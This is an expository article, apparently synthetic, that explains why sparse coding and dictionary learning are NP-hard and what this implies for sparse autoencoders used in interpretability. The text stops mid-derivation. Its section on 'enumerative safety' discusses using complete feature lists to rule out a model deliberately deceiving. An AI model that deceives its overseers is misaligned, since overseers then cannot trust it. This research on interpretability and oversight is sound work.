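# Computational hardness of sparse coding and dictionary learning as a limit on sparse autoencoders

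## Sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and what "computationally hard" means

Sparse coding is the task of describing a vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Researchers in neuroscience and signal processing developed it, largely to describe images. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, now apply it to activations, the vectors that a network computes at each layer. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that they train to rewrite another network's activations as short sums of learned directions, hoping that each direction represents something a person can name. Solving the task exactly is NP-hard, whether the directions are given or must be learned. Roughly, this means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems, for which researchers have found none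 in decades of trying.

### The linear model

Sparse coding starts from an assumption about where the data come from:

x = Dz + noise

Here x is an activation with m entries. The dictionary D is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and each column, called an atom, is a direction of length 1. The sparse code z has one coefficient for each atom, and nearly all of them are zero. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the activation has dimensions (n > m), and this causes most of the difficulty. If n equalled m and the atoms were independent, each x would have exactly one code, which we could find by inverting D. With n > m, the same x has infinitely many codes, so sparsity must be the criterion for choosing one.

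For example, take three atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and the diagonal d₃ = (0.71, 0.71), and let x = (1, 1). Then x equals both d₁ + d₂ and 1.41 × d₃, and any weighted average of these two codes also gives x. The L0 of a code, its number of non-zero entries, is 2 for the first code and 1 for the second. Its L1, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, is 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second. Both are lower for the code that uses the diagonal atom, but in general the code with the lowest L0 need not have the lowest L1.

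Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) give a recent formal statement in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. They require far more atoms than dimensions, a small bound on the number of non-zero coefficients, and low coherence. Coherence is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, and the toy dictionary above has a high coherence of 0.71.

### Why interpretability researchers expect this structure

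The reason to think that a language model's activations look like Dz is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. A feature here is a true direction that generates the activations, such as one for Arabic text or a particular person. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a vector of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features, two dimensions and inputs in which most features were active at once, the network kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning each was usually zero, the network stored more of them, along directions that were not orthogonal.

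Overlap causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference: when one feature is active, a readout along a neighbouring direction picks up some of it. Sparsity keeps interference low because two overlapping features are rarely active together. Two non-negative features can even be stored in opposite directions on a single line, and each recovered by discarding values of the wrong sign. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse two features in one dimension. They find that a decoder with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) recovers both almost perfectly as the features grow sparser, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

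An m-dimensional space can hold only m exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Many features in language models are also probably very sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who must come up less than once in a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). They call it "very unclear" what generalizes from toy models to real networks. Still, superposition would explain the common observation that single neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. If it is right, looking at neurons one by one will not reveal the features. Elhage and colleagues describe finding the feature directions as a fairly standard sparse coding problem.

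### Inferring codes and learning the dictionary

That search involves two tasks, which O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) explicitly separate in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Sparse inference means finding the code z of one activation x when the dictionary D is known. The exact problem is to find the z with the smallest L0 such that Dz matches x to within some tolerance. Dictionary learning means finding D itself from many activations, along with a code for each activation.

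The tasks can fail separately. Suppose a network has a feature for deceptive intent. Even if the dictionary contains an atom for that feature, poor inference may set the atom's coefficient to zero on a text where the feature is active. If the dictionary is wrong, it may have no such atom, and better inference cannot add one. In practice each task depends on the other, since most methods for learning a dictionary also infer codes along the way.

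The classical method works on both in alternation. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, set out to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to small oriented edges. They wrote down a cost with two terms, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on spread-out codes. One of the penalties they tried was the absolute value, which gives L1:

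‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. For each image patch, they held the dictionary fixed and minimized the cost over the code iteratively, stopping when a step changed the cost by less than 1%. After every 100 patches, they adjusted the dictionary slightly to lower the average cost. After about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations, most of the 192 atoms were localized and oriented much like the receptive fields of the cells. They also tested the method on artificial images built from known sparse components, some of them non-orthogonal, and it recovered the components.

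So the method can find a true dictionary, at least in small and clean cases. Olshausen and Field's later paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrated on the overcomplete case. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* reported that the 1996 algorithm tended to break down at low noise and with more overcomplete dictionaries, and proposed a better approximation to the underlying objective.

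### The sparse autoencoder

Solving an optimization problem for every activation is expensive when a researcher has tens of millions of them. An SAE replaces the solver with a trained function, the encoder, which computes the code in one pass:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b a vector of learned offsets, and σ a simple nonlinear function. The decoder then rebuilds the activation linearly, as x̂ = D f(x) plus a constant vector. The columns of D are the dictionary. The entries of f(x) are called latents rather than features, because each is a unit the autoencoder has learned, which may or may not correspond to a feature of the network.

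In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues use a ReLU for σ and the same loss as classical sparse coding, which is squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the L1 norm of the code. They fix the length of every atom because training could otherwise shrink the coefficients and lengthen the atoms to match, which would lower the L1 penalty without making any code sparser. They trained on 5 to 50 million activations from small language models (the Pythia family, with 512 or 1,024 dimensions at the layers used), and a run took under an hour on one graphics card.

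An L1 penalty is known to pull active latents below their proper values, because it penalizes the size of a coefficient as well as its presence. Two later designs, TopK and JumpReLU, control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k largest entries of Wx + b and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is at most k. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a GPT-2 autoencoder that has 131,072 latents and k = 32. JumpReLU leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, learned separately for each latent, and otherwise returns zero. It is usually trained with a penalty on L0 itself, which requires an approximate gradient because L0 changes in jumps. The L0 penalty is now common enough that *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how syntax affects safety training, presents it as the ordinary SAE loss.

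All these designs share the one-pass encoder, which omits a step in Olshausen and Field's solver. Their solver updates an atom's coefficient using the inner product of the atom with x, a sparsity term, and a subtraction for whatever the other active atoms already account for. An encoder computes something like the inner product and applies a threshold, but it has no subtraction step. In the plane example, the inner product of d₁ with x is 1 both when x = (1, 0), where d₁ is the right answer, and when x = (1, 1), where the sparsest code does not use d₁. The iterative solver can distinguish the two cases because, in the second, once d₃ has the coefficient 1.41, subtracting its contribution reduces the inner product for d₁ from 1 to 0. Cunningham and colleagues tie the encoder's weights to the atoms, which leaves only the bias to adjust. An encoder with free weights can do better, but O'Neill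 and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions it must still fall short.

Statisticians call this kind of shortcut amortized inference, because the computation spent training one function is spread over every later input. The amortization gap is the quality lost by using the trained encoder instead of the best inference on the same dictionary.

### Two ways to keep score

Most SAE experiments report explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

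explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and the sums run over a set of test inputs. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. Olshausen and Field's reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance would be an explained variance of 0.9.

Explained variance means little without L0, the average number of active latents. Any m independent directions, including random ones, reconstruct every activation perfectly if the code may use all of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore plot unexplained variance against L0. They found a smooth trade-off with no visible bend and took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one, though they wanted many more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion. Explained variance also doesn't measure whether the missing part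 matters to the network. When they replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures recovery of the features themselves. O'Neill and colleagues define it as

MCC = (1/d) Σ |cᵢⱼ|

where cᵢⱼ is the correlation between true feature i and latent j, and the sum runs over d pairs that match features to latents one to one. An assignment algorithm chooses the pairs. If an SAE matches one of two features at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, its MCC is 0.7. Researchers can compute the score on the codes, which tests inference, or on the atoms, which tests the dictionary. A score of 1 is full recovery, but useless latents do not score exactly 0, because among many random directions some will lie close to a true one by luck. The real restriction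 is that MCC needs the true features. It is available for synthetic data, where the experimenter chose them, and not for an ordinary language model.

### What NP-hardness says about a problem

A manager with 100 employees wants the smallest team whose members together have 30 required skills. Checking a proposed team of eight takes a minute, but finding out whether any team of eight has all the skills could mean checking about 186 billion teams. Computer scientists call this problem set cover. It resembles sparse inference, with the employees corresponding to atoms and the list of skills to the activation.

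The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Set cover is one example. Nearly all specialists believe that no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is called P ≠ NP. Having many candidate solutions does not by itself make a problem hard. A computer can sort a list of 100 names instantly, even though the list has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows how to rewrite every instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new problem.

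*Sparse Estimation for Image and Vision Processing* credits the hardness proof for sparse inference to Natarajan in 1995 and lists the two usual approaches to the problem. These are an exact search, which skips branches that cannot contain the best solution but can still take exponential time, and a greedy method, which adds one atom at a time. The GPT-2 autoencoder above has 32 active latents out of 131,072, which gives around 10¹²⁸ possible active sets, so an exact search is infeasible unless it can rule out most of them without checking each one.

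A manager might settle for a team that is nearly the smallest. Greedy hiring, which always adds the person who brings the most missing skills, never needs more than about four times the minimum number of people when there are 30 skills. This factor grows like the logarithm of the number of skills. Hardness of approximation means that even a near-optimal answer is hard to compute. For set cover, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor substantially better than that logarithm unless P = NP. Such results matter more for SAEs than plain NP-hardness, since nobody expects an SAE to return the exact optimum.

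NP-hardness is a worst-case property. No fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem correctly, but particular instances can still be easy. If each skill belongs to exactly one employee, the manager has no choice to make, and if the atoms are orthogonal, inner products give the code directly. The instances that a hardness proof produces may look nothing like the ones that arise in practice.

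Average-case hardness is a stronger claim than worst-case hardness and usually needs separate evidence. It means that fast algorithms fail on a substantial share of instances drawn from a given probability distribution. For dictionary learning, the natural distribution is a planted model, in which data is generated at random from a hidden dictionary that the algorithm must recover. A problem can be NP-hard and still easy on nearly every draw from such a model. A trained network has one distribution of activations and at most one true dictionary, and neither worst-case theorems nor planted models were designed to describe them.

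### Enumerative safety

How accurate an SAE needs to be depends on its use, and the most demanding use is a safety guarantee. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" was a promising tool for this. They had in mind claims such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). They did not expect to find that a model has no deception feature at all, since a model that represents the world will represent unsavoury things in it. Cunningham and colleagues use the name enumerative safety for the hope that a complete list of a model's features could rule out dangerous behaviour. The list has to be correct, because a latent that blends two features or captures half of one doesn't support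 clear claims about those features. It also has to be complete, because the guarantee covers everything the model does and any missing feature could be dangerous.

Even if sparse coding could be solved perfectly and quickly, the solution might not fully explain a network. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that many features are directions but that some of a network's computation may not pass through them. For example, a network might follow the rules of chess through a collection of heuristics, with no direction that represents how a knight moves.

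Other uses of SAEs require much less. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, concede that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts, but defend them as a way to discover concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Someone looking for new concepts gains from each good latent and loses little when others are wrong or missing.

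## Finding the sparsest code when the dictionary is known

Suppose a researcher already has the true dictionary D, so that only sparse inference remains. For one activation x, the task is

minimize ‖z‖₀ subject to Dz = x

or, if x contains noise, subject to ‖Dz − x‖ ≤ δ for a small tolerance δ. Statisticians study the same problem under the name of sparse linear regression. Their design matrix is D, each dimension of the activation is one of their samples, and each atom is a variable that might help to predict the outcome. Much of what follows comes from that literature and carries over with a change of names.

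### The reduction from set cover

A manager who wants the smallest team with all the required skills can treat the choice as a sparse inference problem. Each employee is a column of D with one row per skill, holding 1 where the employee has the skill and 0 elsewhere, and x is a column of ones. Suppose there are six skills, and Ann has skills 1 to 3, Ben has 3 to 5 and Cal has 4 to 6. Ann's and Cal's columns add up to x, so the two of them have every skill, and the code that selects them has an L0 of 2.

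The active atoms of any code that fits x form a team with all the skills. If nobody on the team had skill 5, the fifth row of Dz = x would be 0 = 1. But a team with all the skills doesn't always give a code. For example, one employee with skills 1 to 4 and another with skills 4 to 6 have all the skills between them, but their columns add up to 2 in the fourth row, and no other coefficients fit x. A team with all the skills is guaranteed to give a code only if no two members share a skill.

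Natarajan's 1995 proof starts from a variant called exact cover by 3-sets, in which every employee has exactly three skills. If there are 3q skills in all, q employees can cover them only if no two share a skill, so a code with q active atoms exists exactly when such a team does. Natarajan allowed for a small reconstruction error. Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda proved a similar result in 1997. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2017) restate it in *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions* as the problem of deciding whether there is a code with at most M active atoms and an error of at most ε.

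Approximating the lowest L0 is hard too. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, applies the construction to set cover instances in which either some k employees cover all m skills without overlap, or every team that covers them has at least about k ln(m) members. An algorithm that always came within a factor slightly below ln(m) of the lowest L0 could tell the two cases apart, which is NP-hard. The nonzero coefficients of the small code in this proof are all 1, so the problem remains hard if codes must be non-negative, as an SAE's usually are. Rescaling the columns to length 1 doesn't make the problem easier either, because it changes the size of the coefficients but not which of them are zero.

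### More atoms and some error

An SAE can use 40 latents where 30 would do without much harm, and it doesn't have to reconstruct its input perfectly. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) shows that sparse coding can remain hard even when an algorithm may use extra atoms and leave some error. Suppose there are n atoms, and some code with k active atoms reproduces x exactly. The algorithm may use k · g atoms, where g grows faster than any power of log n but slower than any fixed power of n, and it may leave a squared error that grows with m. Under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a code. With a further conjecture, the result holds even when g is as large as a small fixed power of n.

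A short warm-up proof handles the error by stacking r copies of the set cover matrix on top of one another. A perfect team still gives a perfect code, because it works in every copy. But a team that lacks a skill leaves a squared error of at least 1 in each copy, and so at least r in total, where r can be made large.

The all-zero code has a squared error of only m, so the permitted error is still a shrinking share of the total. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an SAE that leaves a fixed tenth of the variance unexplained. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (Price, Silwal and Zhou, 2022) proves a related hardness result assuming only P ≠ NP. It applies even when the algorithm may use any constant factor more atoms and only has to come within any chosen multiple of the best possible error. The argument starts from instances whose best error is exactly zero, so the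 multiple permits no error on them.

Some SAEs minimize squared error plus λ times L0 instead of fixing either one. Chen and colleagues prove that getting within λ · m^a · n^b of the minimum total is NP-hard for any non-negative a and b that sum to less than 1. Each active atom adds λ to the total, so this gap is equivalent to m^a · n^b superfluous atoms. Their theorem holds for any penalty that bends downwards as a coefficient grows. This includes most of the proposed compromises between L0 and L1, but not L1 itself, which is a straight line.

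The remaining option is exhaustive search. *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (2021) concludes, from conjectures about other well-studied problems, that no algorithm is much faster in the worst case. When an exact code exists and a small error is acceptable, Price and colleagues roughly halve the exponent in the running time by storing all combinations of k/2 atoms and searching for two that add up to x. With 16,384 atoms and k = 32, their method would still have to store more than 10⁵⁴ combinations.

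### A fixed dictionary and random instances

In the proofs so far, the matrix is part of the puzzle, and an adversary may choose a new one each time. An SAE's dictionary stays the same for every activation, so one might hope to study it once and then infer codes quickly. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, show that this hope can fail. They fix the matrix in advance and generate x as Dz plus random noise of variance σ². The measure is prediction error, the average squared difference between the algorithm's noiseless reconstruction and the true one. Exhaustive search achieves a prediction error of about

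σ² k log(n) / m

whatever the matrix. The standard L1 method, cut down to its k largest coefficients, has a guarantee that is worse by a factor of 1/γ², where γ is the restricted eigenvalue constant of the matrix. If γ is near zero, D multiplies some nearly sparse code to almost nothing, and two quite different sparse codes can then give nearly the same activation. A γ of 0.01 makes the guarantee 10,000 times weaker. Zhang and colleagues construct matrices for which every polynomial-time algorithm that returns k active atoms suffers essentially this loss on some code. An algorithm written for that one matrix suffers it too, provided the program's length stays within a bound set beforehand.

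Zhang and colleagues' result concerns prediction, but interpretability researchers usually care more about which atoms are active. A small γ makes the active atoms harder to identify, and extra computing power cannot overcome this because noise hides the difference between the competing codes. The result also does not rule out a fast algorithm that predicts well by using more than k atoms. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) describes the known lower bounds for algorithms allowed to use more than k atoms as limited.

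All of these results are worst-case, at least in the code. *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) gives evidence for average-case hardness. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. Cryptographers have built new encryption standards on the belief that it is hard to find the lattice point nearest to a given point, even when the two are close together. Gupte and colleagues use a version in which the unknown whole numbers are all 1 or −1. They divide the d unknown signs into k groups and create one atom for every possible pattern of signs within a group. A code that takes one atom from each group then produces a lattice point, and extra rows in the matrix enforce the choice of one per group. A fast algorithm for sparse regression would therefore quickly solve lattice problems that researchers have tried to solve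 for decades. Combined with earlier work on lattices, the construction gives a probability distribution over regression problems that are hard on average. Gupte and colleagues know of no earlier result of this kind.

They acknowledge its main weakness, which is that the matrices in this distribution are singular, with γ = 0. They also have a result for well-behaved random matrices, but only with so few dimensions that many sparse codes fit the same x and no algorithm could identify the one that generated it. Without noise, L1 minimization recovers the true code whenever γ is above zero. As Gupte and colleagues point out, any proof that the noiseless problem is NP-hard must therefore use matrices with γ = 0, unless P = NP. The set cover matrices also have γ = 0.

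*Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* assumes that the set of active variables is uniformly random and places no conditions on the matrix. This assumption makes efficient prediction possible, but it probably doesn't hold for a language model's features. For example, a feature for French text and one for Paris will be active together far more often than chance.

### How the fast methods work

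The usual alternative to minimizing L0 is to minimize L1, which is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Without noise, the problem is to minimize ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x. This is basis pursuit, and any linear programming solver can handle it. With noise, the usual problem is the Lasso, which minimizes Olshausen and Field's objective with half the weight on the squared error. L1 produces exact zeros because it pulls small coefficients towards zero as strongly as large ones, whereas the pull of a squared penalty weakens as a coefficient shrinks, leaving small coefficients nonzero.

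A simple solver for the Lasso is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts with z = 0 and repeats one update, which *Towards understanding residual and dilated dense neural networks via convolutional sparse coding* writes in an equivalent form:

z ← S(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L)

The vector x − Dz is the residual, the part of the activation that the current code does not reconstruct. ISTA takes the inner product of each atom with the residual, adds 1/L times this product to the atom's coefficient, and then applies S, which moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/L and stops at zero. The constant L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, or the updates may overshoot. FISTA, a faster variant, applies the same update at a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. After t updates, the gap between its objective and the minimum shrinks in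 proportion to 1/t², compared with 1/t for ISTA. The first ISTA update, starting from zero, takes inner products and applies a threshold, much like an SAE encoder with tied weights. From the second update on, ISTA also subtracts the current reconstruction Dz from x, which the encoder does not do.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) is greedy and works with L0 directly:

1. Set the residual equal to x.
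2. Add the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest in absolute value.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares, and recompute the residual.
4. Return to step 2 until the residual is small enough or k atoms are active.

The refitting in step 3 lets OMP correct the size of an earlier coefficient. It never takes back the choice of an atom.

### Four atoms in three dimensions

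A small dictionary is enough to trip up all of these methods. Take the atoms

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), d₄ = (0, 0, 1)

and suppose that the features d₁ and d₂ are both active with strength 1, so that x = (1, 1, 0). The true code is (1, 1, 0, 0). But 1.5 × d₃ is (1, 1, 0.5), and taking away half of d₄ gives x again, so (0, 0, 1.5, −0.5) fits equally well. Both codes have an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2, and no single atom fits x. Neither criterion can pick out the true code.

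L1 minimization may return a mixture of the two codes instead of either one, because every weighted average of them also fits x and has an L1 norm of 2. With λ = 0.1 and L = 2, ISTA converges to about (0.48, 0.48, 0.63, −0.11), which has all four atoms active.

OMP chooses the wrong code. The inner products of x with the four atoms are 1, 1, 1.33 and 0, so it starts with d₃, which resembles both active features. Subtracting d₃ with its best coefficient, 4/3, leaves a residual of (0.11, 0.11, −0.44), which has its largest inner product, in absolute value, with d₄. Refitting gives coefficients of 1.5 for d₃ and −0.5 for d₄, and OMP stops with a perfect reconstruction from two features that were not active.

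Requiring non-negative coefficients restores uniqueness here. The third entry of x is 0, and only d₃ and d₄ have nonzero third entries. Both are positive, so they can cancel only if one coefficient is negative. A greedy search under this constraint still starts with d₃, but then adds d₁ and d₂, and the final refit reduces the coefficient of d₃ to zero. The constraint is natural because a ReLU enforces it, but it doesn't always guarantee a unique sparsest code. If x changes slightly to (1, 1, 0.1), then (1, 1, 0, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0) are both non-negative codes with three active atoms, and no non-negative code has fewer. Their L1 norms are 2.1 and 1.9, so minimizing the L1 norm would choose the one with d₃.

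### When the sparsest code is easy to find

The ambiguity in the example arises because d₃ has an inner product of 2/3 with each of the atoms it displaces. It disappears if all the atoms are far enough apart and few enough are active.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes with at most k active atoms each give the same x, their difference is a linear dependence among at most 2k atoms. So if 2k is less than the spark, no two such codes can give the same x. In the four-atom dictionary, any three atoms are independent but all four are dependent, so the spark is 4. This guarantees uniqueness for codes with one active atom but not for codes with two.

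The coherence, μ, gives a lower bound on the spark. In any dependence among s atoms, the atom with the largest coefficient must cancel against the other s − 1, and each of those can contribute at most a share μ of what is needed. So s − 1 is at least 1/μ, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Under the same condition, both OMP and L1 minimization find the code. For OMP, let c be the largest absolute value among the coefficients. The inner product of x with the corresponding atom has magnitude at least c(1 − (k−1)μ), because each of the other k − 1 active atoms can cancel at most cμ. For an inactive atom, the magnitude is at most ckμ. The first bound is larger whenever μ < 1/(2k−1), which is the same condition rearranged, so OMP picks an active atom. The new residual is again a combination of the k active atoms, so the argument repeats and OMP finishes after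 at most k steps. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) relaxes the requirement when some coefficients are much larger than others. The requirement then approaches μ < 1/k, and the paper proves that no guarantee based on coherence alone can go further.

How many active atoms does this allow in practice? A realistic SAE might have m = 2,304 dimensions and n = 16,384 atoms. With so many atoms in the space, some must come close together, and the Welch bound says how close:

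μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) ≈ 0.019

Even for a perfectly spread dictionary of this size, the guarantee therefore covers at most 26 active atoms, or about 51 in Herzet and colleagues' most favourable case. The GPT-2 autoencoder with 131,072 latents has 32 active at a time. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-dimensional activations, for which the Welch bound is 0.036 and the guarantee covers at most 14 active atoms. A trained dictionary is unlikely to reach the bound, since the usual loss does not spread the atoms evenly. If a single pair of atoms has an inner product of 0.5, the condition becomes k < 1.5 for the whole dictionary, however well separated the other atoms are.

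Guarantees for random dictionaries reach much further. They rest on the restricted isometry property (RIP), which requires that D nearly preserve the length of every code with at most k active atoms:

(1 − δₖ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖²

Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, cite a theorem that L1 minimization recovers every code with k active atoms if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41. A dictionary of random directions is very likely to meet this condition if m is at least C · k log(n/k), where the constant C depends on the theorem. For the SAE with 2,304 dimensions, C = 10 would allow 38 active atoms and C = 2 would allow about 280. This limit grows almost in proportion to the dimension m, while the coherence limit grows only in proportion to √m.

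A random dictionary of this size has a coherence of roughly 0.12, worse than the Welch bound, because among 134 million pairs of atoms a few will be unusually close. At that coherence, the coherence condition guarantees recovery of only up to four active atoms. But the condition assumes the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With 100 active atoms of strength 1, each overlapping an inactive atom by 0.019, the inactive atom could receive a false signal of 1.9, larger than the real ones. In a random dictionary, about half of the overlaps are negative, so most of the interference cancels and the typical false signal is about 0.2. A trained dictionary may not benefit in the same way, because interference adds up if features that are often active together also have similar directions.

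### Checking a given dictionary

To apply the stronger guarantees to an actual SAE, a researcher would have to verify that its dictionary has the RIP, which Tillmann and Pfetsch prove is NP-hard in general. They first show that computing the spark is NP-hard by reducing to it the clique problem of deciding whether a social network contains k people who all know one another. They build a matrix with a row for each person, a column for each pair of acquaintances and some additional rows, so that k(k−1)/2 columns are linearly dependent exactly when such a group exists. A small dependent set of atoms is also the most extreme violation of the RIP, so they can extend the result to computing δₖ and even to confirming that δₖ is below a given value.

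Coherence, by contrast, requires only the 134 million inner products, which a graphics card can compute in seconds. It can also show that a dictionary fails the RIP condition. δ₂, the constant for codes with two active atoms, equals the coherence, and δ₂ₖ is at least as large, so a single pair of atoms with an inner product above 0.41 rules out that guarantee for every k. However, no fast method is known that can confirm the condition for every dictionary that satisfies it.

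L1 minimization can still succeed when a dictionary fails the RIP, because the RIP is sufficient but not necessary. The nullspace property is both necessary and sufficient. It requires that, in every nonzero vector that D maps to zero, the k largest entries in absolute value make up less than half of the L1 norm. In the four-atom example, these vectors are all multiples of (−2/3, −2/3, 1, −1/3). The largest entry accounts for 0.375 of the norm, so L1 minimization recovers every code with one active atom. The two largest account for 0.625, so it fails for some codes with two. The entries for d₁ and d₂ account for exactly half, which is why the two codes for x = (1, 1, 0) tie. The property is easy to check by hand with four atoms, but Tillmann and Pfetsch show that checking it is also NP-hard for dictionaries in general. Polynomial-time methods can bound the share of the norm in the k largest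 entries for a particular dictionary, but the bound may be too loose to show whether the property holds.

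## Learning the dictionary from data

An interpretability researcher never starts with the true dictionary, so the atoms have to come from the activations too. Put p activations side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their codes as the columns of a matrix Z. The noiseless problem is then

minimize ‖Z‖₀ subject to DZ = X

where ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries in all the codes together, and the researcher fixes the number of atoms n in advance.

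The problem is trivial if the dictionary can have as many atoms as there are activations. As Tillmann points out, every activation can then be an atom, and each code needs only one nonzero entry. SAEs are trained on far more activations than they have atoms. Cunningham and colleagues used at least 5 million activations, which would be about 38 per atom even for a dictionary as large as the GPT-2 autoencoder's, which has 131,072 latents.

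Most practical algorithms alternate between inferring codes and updating the dictionary, so they face an NP-hard problem in every round. Tillmann notes that this doesn't prove that learning is hard, since another algorithm might find the dictionary without solving those problems. Proving that learning is hard requires reducing a known hard problem to dictionary learning itself.

### Sparsifying a matrix

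Tillmann starts from matrix sparsification. The input is a matrix M with more columns than rows, and the task is to find an invertible matrix B such that BM has as few nonzero entries as possible. Multiplying by B replaces each row of M with a linear combination of the rows of M. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) has seven nonzero entries. Subtracting the second row from the first gives (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0), which have four.

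The columns of M can be treated as four activations in the plane, three equal to (1, 1) and one equal to (1, 0). The sparsest codes come from a dictionary with one atom along (1, 1) and one along (1, 0), because each activation then needs only one atom. This is the same solution in another form, since the dictionary is the inverse of B and the codes are the entries of BM. In general, if the number of atoms equals the number of dimensions m and the activations span the whole space, D must be invertible, so Z = D⁻¹X. Finding the best D is then the same as finding the best B. As with sparse inference, rescaling the atoms to length 1 makes no difference.

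Matrix sparsification was already known to be NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. That reduction produces matrices of zeros and ones, so dictionary learning is NP-hard in the strong sense, meaning that the difficulty doesn't depend on extremely large or finely tuned numbers in the data.

The proof uses only square dictionaries, for which inverting D gives every code. Learning the dictionary can therefore be hard even when finding the codes is easy, and a perfect encoder would not remove the difficulty.

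Approximation is hard as well. Tillmann shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of

2^(log^(1−ε) m)

of the lowest possible number of nonzero entries, for any ε above zero. This requires an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that some problems in NP can't be solved even in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent may grow like a power of log m. The factor grows faster than any power of log m but more slowly than any fixed power of m. With m = 2,304 and logarithms to base 2, it is about 10 for ε = 0.5 and about 440 for ε = 0.1. These figures only illustrate the formula, because the theorem concerns growth as m increases and fixes no value for a particular m. It also requires DZ to equal X exactly, which no SAE achieves.

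### Two atoms are enough

Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, prove hardness for a version that allows reconstruction error:

minimize ‖X − DZ‖² subject to at most k nonzero entries in each code

Dictionary learning is close to the problem a TopK autoencoder is trained to solve. It is NP-hard even when k = 1 and the dictionary has two atoms, where inferring a code only requires choosing the better of the two.

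Their proof uses the densest cut problem. Given a network of N people and their friendships, the task is to split the people into groups P and Q so that the number of friendships between the groups, divided by |P| × |Q|, is as large as possible. Each person becomes an activation, and each friendship becomes a dimension. If Ann and Ben are friends, their friendship's dimension is 1 for Ann, −1 for Ben and 0 for everyone else.

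Suppose for the moment that every nonzero coefficient must equal 1. Each activation is then approximated by one of the two atoms, and the best atom for a group is the average of its members. When we add up the members of a group, a friendship within the group contributes 1 and −1, which cancel, so only friendships with the other group remain. If there are F friendships in all and C of them cross between the groups, the total squared error works out as

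2F − N × C / (|P| × |Q|)

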